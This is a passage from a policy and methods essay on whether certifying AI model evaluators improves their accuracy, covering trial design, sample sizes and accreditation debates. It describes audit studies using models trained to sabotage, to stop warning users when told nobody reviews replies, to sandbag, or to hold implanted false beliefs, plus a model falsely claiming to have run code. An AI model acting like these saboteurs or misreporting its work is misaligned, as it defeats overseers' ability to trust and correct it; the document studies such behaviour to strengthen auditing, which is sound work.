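Outsiders have trouble checking METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same documents, and readers could not tell which conclusion was better supported.

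### What counts as a qualified evaluator?

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for evaluators who work inside a company, and that it hoped to help establish good practice. For now, developers use their own criteria. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models, including how such tests go wrong, and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. These criteria resemble the qualifications and independence that a laboratory inspector might check. They do not require an evaluator to have found a planted behaviour or correctly cleared a harmless model.

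Marks and colleagues, Taylor and colleagues, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not compare certified evaluators with uncertified ones, so their exercises provide no evidence on whether certification improves accuracy. Certification would also apply to people and organisations, but the largest of the three exercises tested a piece of software.

One of OpenAI's new pilots could produce more direct evidence about the quality of tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. But the reviewers will face the same difficulty as METR unless they use models whose behaviour they already know.

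The AI researcher Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing auditing before the science can support it. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on a test only because it was trained to. Chinese laboratories had a similar problem with the tuberculosis drug pyrazinamide, and years of proficiency testing did not solve it. The comparison is less discouraging for narrower questions whose answers evaluators can check, such as whether a model can complete a particular software task.

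## What would show that certifying AI evaluators improves their findings?

The best evidence would come from a trial in which a lottery decided which evaluation teams could get certified first. All the teams would search for faults in models whose faults the organisers already knew, and the organisers would compare how often certified and uncertified teams missed one. Nobody has run such a trial. A simple version would need about 110 teams, 55 in each group, which is probably more than exist, but introducing certification in stages could cut the total to about 32.

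### What to measure

The most important outcome is the share of real problems that an evaluator finds. Researchers also have to report the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless models that the evaluator flags, because an evaluator who flags every model will never miss a problem. In *CrossAudit* (2026), AI auditors checked research work, some of which contained planted faults, and one auditor rejected all ten items without planted faults. Many of its objections were technically valid, so researchers also need to check that these items have no other faults.

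Undecided cases need their own category, as inconclusive bullet comparisons do. *EnvOS* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents that operate computers, warns against counting undecided cases as successes and separately tracks cases where the expected answer is disputed.

Agreement between evaluators is a weaker outcome, but researchers can measure it on commercial models, which have no answer key. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. Two evaluators who each flag 10% of models at random will agree 82% of the time, mostly because both clear most models. If two evaluators with the same flag rates agree 90% of the time, they have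 achieved (90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 44%, of the possible improvement over chance. Even perfect agreement would not prove the evaluators right, since they may miss the same problems.

An evaluator's stated confidence should also match the results, so about 80% of the models it calls 80% likely to be dangerous should turn out to be dangerous. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, recorded stated confidence in a test of Anthropic's own auditing. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, though not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

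A common way to score such answers is to square the gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a saboteur, 0 for a harmless model) and average the results, so lower scores are better. An evaluator who said 97% for the three saboteurs and 50% for the two harmless models would score 0.10, while one who said 60% for all five would score 0.24. But five models are too few to judge an evaluator. Even if an evaluator classifies all five correctly, the true detection rate could be as low as 29% and the false-alarm rate as high as 84% (95% confidence limits).

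A study of certification should not count passing an inspection or an announced test as an outcome. Evaluators would have to pass these to be certified, so pass rates would show a benefit even if nobody's work had improved. Good paperwork is not an adequate measure either. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own checks of safety tests and found that the conclusions could result from technical details that the reported numbers did not show. Their case study covered only two models and five tests, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

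### Who should go first?

AI evaluators who volunteer for certification will probably differ from those who don't, as may have been true of laboratories that sought accreditation. Since a new scheme is likely to have a queue anyway, a certifying body could avoid this problem by taking applications from everyone and processing them in random order.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, so that developers could not choose their own. Such a clearinghouse would make it easy to test whether certification improves findings. If it assigned audits at random, certified evaluators would not systematically get easier models or more cooperative developers.

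Without a lottery, researchers could compare teams just above and just below the pass mark. If the mark is 70, teams that score 69 and 71 probably differ mainly by luck, yet only one of them gets the certificate. This comparison needs far more teams than a lottery does, because most will score too far from the mark to be included. Teams on both sides have also already prepared for the assessment, so the comparison measures the effect of holding a certificate and leaves out anything they learned while preparing. In the laboratory evidence, the largest gains appeared during preparation.

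In either design, researchers must count teams that fail or drop out as members of their original groups. Otherwise the certified group will look better simply because its weakest members have left, as happened with Canadian laboratories that lost their accreditation.

Both groups also need to take their tests in the same months, because evaluators increasingly use AI models to do the searching. Better models will improve everyone's results, much as better analysers improved results at all laboratories.

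### Test models that behave like real ones

Planted behaviours raise the commutability problem again. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models trained on a narrow subject. An AI agent could work out what the extra training had been for by comparing each model's internal activity with that of the original version. The traces were probably stronger than those ordinary, more varied training would leave. The paper recommends mixing as much unrelated material as possible into the training data.

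Some planted changes are easy to find without looking inside the model. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on invented documents to accept false facts. Asking such a model whether it had any "surprising beliefs" often exposed the false fact, because the documents kept describing it as surprising. An evaluator who knew this trick would score well on these models, but it wouldn't help them examine a commercial one.

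Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. Test organisers often train a model not to confess, whereas a behaviour that arose by accident may appear when anyone tries the right prompt. A test could therefore overstate or understate how well evaluators find natural behaviours, and one organiser's choices could decide whether most evaluators pass. In Sheshadri and colleagues' test, for example, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models but barely helped on another.

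Organisers need to prepare the harmless models as carefully as the faulty ones. If the harmless models are left untrained, an evaluator can pass by detecting signs of training without finding the faulty behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built better controls by training models in pairs. In one pair, the faulty model stopped warning users about danger when its instructions said that nobody would review its replies. The other model was trained with the same instructions but learned to warn users every time.

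The harmless models used as controls can also make a test too easy or too hard. Treutlein and colleagues' controls behaved worse than Anthropic's commercial models, which made the saboteurs harder to spot. The automated auditor found only one of the three, and a person had to read the most suspicious conversations to find the other two. Treutlein and colleagues say that with better-behaved controls, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three. The result also suggests a trial should test people together with the software they normally use, since certifying either one separately might be little evidence of how well they perform together.

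Behaviours that arose in ordinary training would make the most realistic tests. Kane and colleagues used two that other researchers had found. Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Organisers could test the same teams on both natural and planted behaviours. If the teams that did best on one kind also did best on the other, planted behaviours would be an acceptable substitute for natural ones.

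The answer key for natural behaviours is incomplete, because nobody can list everything a model might do. Kane and colleagues' technique might eventually help check whether a model has a suspected behaviour. They trained a small fraction of a model's parameters on examples of the behaviour and measured how much the model picked up, since a model that already has the behaviour should need less training. With 5% of its parameters trained, Qwen reached 64% of its fully trained level for pretending to have run code, but 0% for two behaviours it was not known to have. They have not measured how often the technique is wrong, so it is not yet a reference method.

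The answer key for planted behaviours may itself contain errors. Before using 13 models from Sheshadri and colleagues' collection, Kane and colleagues checked whether each one showed its planted behaviour in more than half of its replies to suitable prompts, and much more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. The 13 were smaller versions of the 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues mainly tested, so the main set may be sounder. If a model hardly ever misbehaves, an evaluator who reports nothing wrong with it may be right, but the organiser would still record a miss.

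Organisers will also need new models for each round. Sheshadri and colleagues published their models and training data, which helps research but makes the collection useless as an examination, since anyone can tune a tool to it. Answers can also leak by accident. The answer key for *CrossAudit* was meant to stay sealed, but a mistake in the file settings exposed it, and anyone could have reconstructed it from the public code anyway. It would be safer if one organisation built the models, another kept the key, and neither sold auditing tools.

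### Can organisers disguise a test?

Laboratories made far more errors on disguised blood samples than on samples labelled as tests, so a trial that used only announced tests might measure how hard evaluators try when they know they are being tested. Evaluators should therefore receive at least some of the models disguised as ordinary work. Hundl and colleagues' test cases were disguised this way at Houston's crime laboratory, with help from the police, and analysts seldom recognised them.

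Disguise is most practical when an evaluator tests a model remotely. The developer could provide access to a faulty model under a code name, as it would for a real one, and the evaluator would see only the replies. The faulty model would have to be about as capable as the developer's other models, or evaluators would soon recognise it. Only the developer could make such a model, but Treutlein and colleagues showed that it can be done. They trained a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly on records of real work at Anthropic.

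Blind proficiency testing is hardly practical for evaluators who work inside a company. They read internal documents and talk to the staff who trained the model, so the developer would have to forge a history for the test model and ask many employees to lie. Crime laboratories also handle enough cases to hide a few tests among them, but an AI evaluator may examine only a handful of models a year, each taking weeks.

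As a compromise, evaluators could agree in advance that some of the models they receive over the next year will be tests. The organiser would tell them which ones after they had submitted their findings but before anyone published or acted on them. Evaluators would then try hard on every model, which would also benefit the real audits. An outside organiser would have to choose when to send the tests, because a developer could otherwise send easy ones to help an evaluator it liked.

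### How many audits would a trial need?

Suppose that uncertified teams miss 40% of planted problems and certification reduces this to 25%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% risk of finding one that does not exist. For independent audits, the number needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

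Here p₁ is 0.40, p₂ is 0.25, and p̄ is their average, 0.325. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% power.

- The first part is 1.96 × √0.43875, or 1.298.
- The second part is 0.842 × √0.4275, or 0.551.
- Their sum is 1.849, and its square is 3.419.
- Dividing by 0.15², or 0.0225, gives 152 audits in each group.

But audits by the same team are not independent, because a team that misses one problem is more likely to miss the next. If each team does five audits and the correlation between them is 0.2, the researchers must multiply the number of audits needed by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8. That gives 274 audits, or 55 teams, in each group. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI evaluators. If it were only 0.05, 37 teams in each group would be enough. Giving each team ten audits instead of five would reduce the number of teams less. With a correlation of 0.2, the trial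 would still need 43 in each group.

Finding 110 teams would be difficult. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) mentions an estimate of 161 British AI assurance firms, but "assurance" includes checking a company's policies and paperwork, and many of these firms have probably never searched a model for hidden behaviour. Researchers could use fewer teams if they tested each one with and without certification, because lasting differences in skill between teams would then matter much less.

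| Design | Teams | Audits per team | Total audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups | 110 | 5 | 550 |
| Crossover: each team works both with and without certification, in random order | 26 | 10 | 260 |
| Phased: four groups gain certification one after another, with a test round before the first and after each | 32 | 25 | 800 |

The last two rows assume that each team's skill stays the same apart from the effect of certification, and that outside changes affect all teams equally. A true crossover would need half the teams to gain certification first and then lose it along with everything they had learned, which is impossible. A crossover could work for one component of certification, such as a required checklist. Each team would use the checklist on some models and its own method on others, though habits from using one could carry over to the other.

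The phased design is more realistic, and no team has to go without certification permanently. It requires fewer teams but no fewer audits. In the British sandbagging exercise, the searchers initially had 160 person-hours for five models. At that pace, 800 audits would take about 25,600 hours, or roughly 15 years of one person's work. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor judged five models in two hours, after software had produced about 2,100 test conversations. At this faster pace, 800 audits would take 320 hours. A trial of quick audits would be feasible, but its results might not apply to slow ones.

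These totals cover only faulty models. To detect a rise in false alarms from 10% to 20%, each group in the simple design would also need about 199 audits of harmless models, before adjusting for correlation.

Errors in the answer key would add more audits. If a fifth of the "faulty" models never showed their planted behaviour and every team missed those, the miss rates would be 52% and 40% instead of 40% and 25%, and the number of independent audits needed in each group would rise from 152 to about 270. Checking beforehand that the models show the planted behaviour is much cheaper than adding teams.

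### What could researchers learn, and when?

Within a year, an organiser could run a joint round for about ten teams, each examining five faulty and five harmless models. This would produce the first comparable error rates for human evaluators, though it would not show whether certification works. The rates would be rough. With the same correlation of 0.2, a detection rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The round would also give a first estimate of the correlation, which researchers need to plan a larger trial.

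Such a round could also begin to test proposed entry requirements for assessors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that assessors should have a record of red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its weaknesses) and strong internal security. If experienced teams found no more planted problems than newcomers over several rounds, requiring experience would exclude people without improving the findings. Britain already has organisations that could run this work. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the government's consortium has put BCS, the professional body for IT, in charge of professional certification, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute lead on measurement.

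A phased trial with some disguised models would take several years but would provide the strongest evidence anyone is likely to get. The next strongest would be a comparison of evaluators just above and just below the pass mark, followed by a comparison of how certified and uncertified teams changed over the same period. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified evaluators would be the weakest, but it will probably appear first because a certifying body can produce it from its own records.

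Researchers may never learn directly whether certified evaluators find more of the dangerous behaviour in commercial models, or whether they prevent catastrophes, which are too rare to compare. Researchers could get some evidence by counting the problems that an evaluator missed and that came to light after release. But users look harder for faults in popular models, and certified evaluators may get the riskiest models.

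The organisers should decide before the trial which results would count against certification. One would be that certified teams improved on announced tests but not on disguised ones. Another would be that they found more problems only because they flagged more models of every kind. A third would be a difference too small to justify the cost, but a trial of this size could not establish that very precisely. If both groups missed 40% of problems, the trial would rule out certification lowering the miss rate by more than about 11 percentage points. It would not rule out a reduction of five points, which might still be worthwhile for the most dangerous models.

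### Should certification wait for the evidence?

Audits of AI companies will go ahead whether or not anyone certifies the auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Supporters of early certification can therefore argue that waiting for better evidence would let unqualified auditors do the work in the meantime.

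Brundage and colleagues' best argument is about independence, and it does not depend on any claim about accuracy. An inspector can check whether an evaluator owns shares in the company it audits or expects a job there. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. They propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Some of the 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would presumably apply for accreditation.

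Certification could also help courts and legislators handle liability. Auditors are usually much smaller than the companies they audit, and one lawsuit over an unwelcome finding could ruin them, so they may refuse to examine the riskiest systems. NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications and internet policy, has noted that for independent evaluation to work well, it may need both exposure to liability and protection from it. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Someone would first have to define that practice, and a certifying body is an obvious candidate.

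One argument for certification is that it could at least exclude people who are not competent to audit. Laboratory accreditation and PT seem better at catching very poor performers than at improving good ones, and AI certification might be useful in the same way. According to the UK government, buyers cannot easily judge the quality of existing AI assurance certificates, and no organisation accredited by the national accreditation body issues one. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, argues that careful auditors may lose work to cheap and superficial competitors as a result. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) also asks who will audit the AI auditors. Both writers have a commercial interest, and Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance.

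One objection to certification is its cost. A survey cited by the UK government found that certifying the security of computer products took six months to a year on average, and that many firms avoided it because of the expense. AI evaluation depends heavily on small non-profits and academic researchers, who could least afford certification. If they left, the average quality of evaluators might rise, but fewer problems might be found overall.

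Certification may also give false assurance by persuading the public that a model is safe when the evaluator had little chance of finding what was wrong with it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The risk is greater if the certificate covers something other than the evaluator's ability to find problems. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, is working on accreditation for organisations that certify AI management systems. A management-system certificate might show that a company is well organised, but, like ISO 9001 certification in blood-grouping laboratories, it would not establish technical competence.

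Certification could also make methods harder to change while the field is still developing. Glucose testing changes slowly enough for a standard to stay useful for years, but an AI auditing method may stop working on the next generation of models. The UK government concluded in 2025 that setting up a regulated professional body immediately "may be premature", and that certifying methods could imply a consensus that did not exist. It decided to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills that assurance work requires. Brundage and colleagues favour accreditation but worry that rigid standards could turn audits into box-ticking and that companies would learn to satisfy whatever measure the auditors used.

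These objections apply much more to certifying accuracy than to certifying independence. A certifying body could start with rules on conflicts of interest, security and honest reporting, and wait for a trial to show that certified evaluators find more problems before claiming that they do. It should still introduce the scheme in stages, so that certified evaluators can be compared with similar uncertified ones. The United States lost the chance to make this kind of comparison between laboratories when it made proficiency testing compulsory for almost all of them in 1994.
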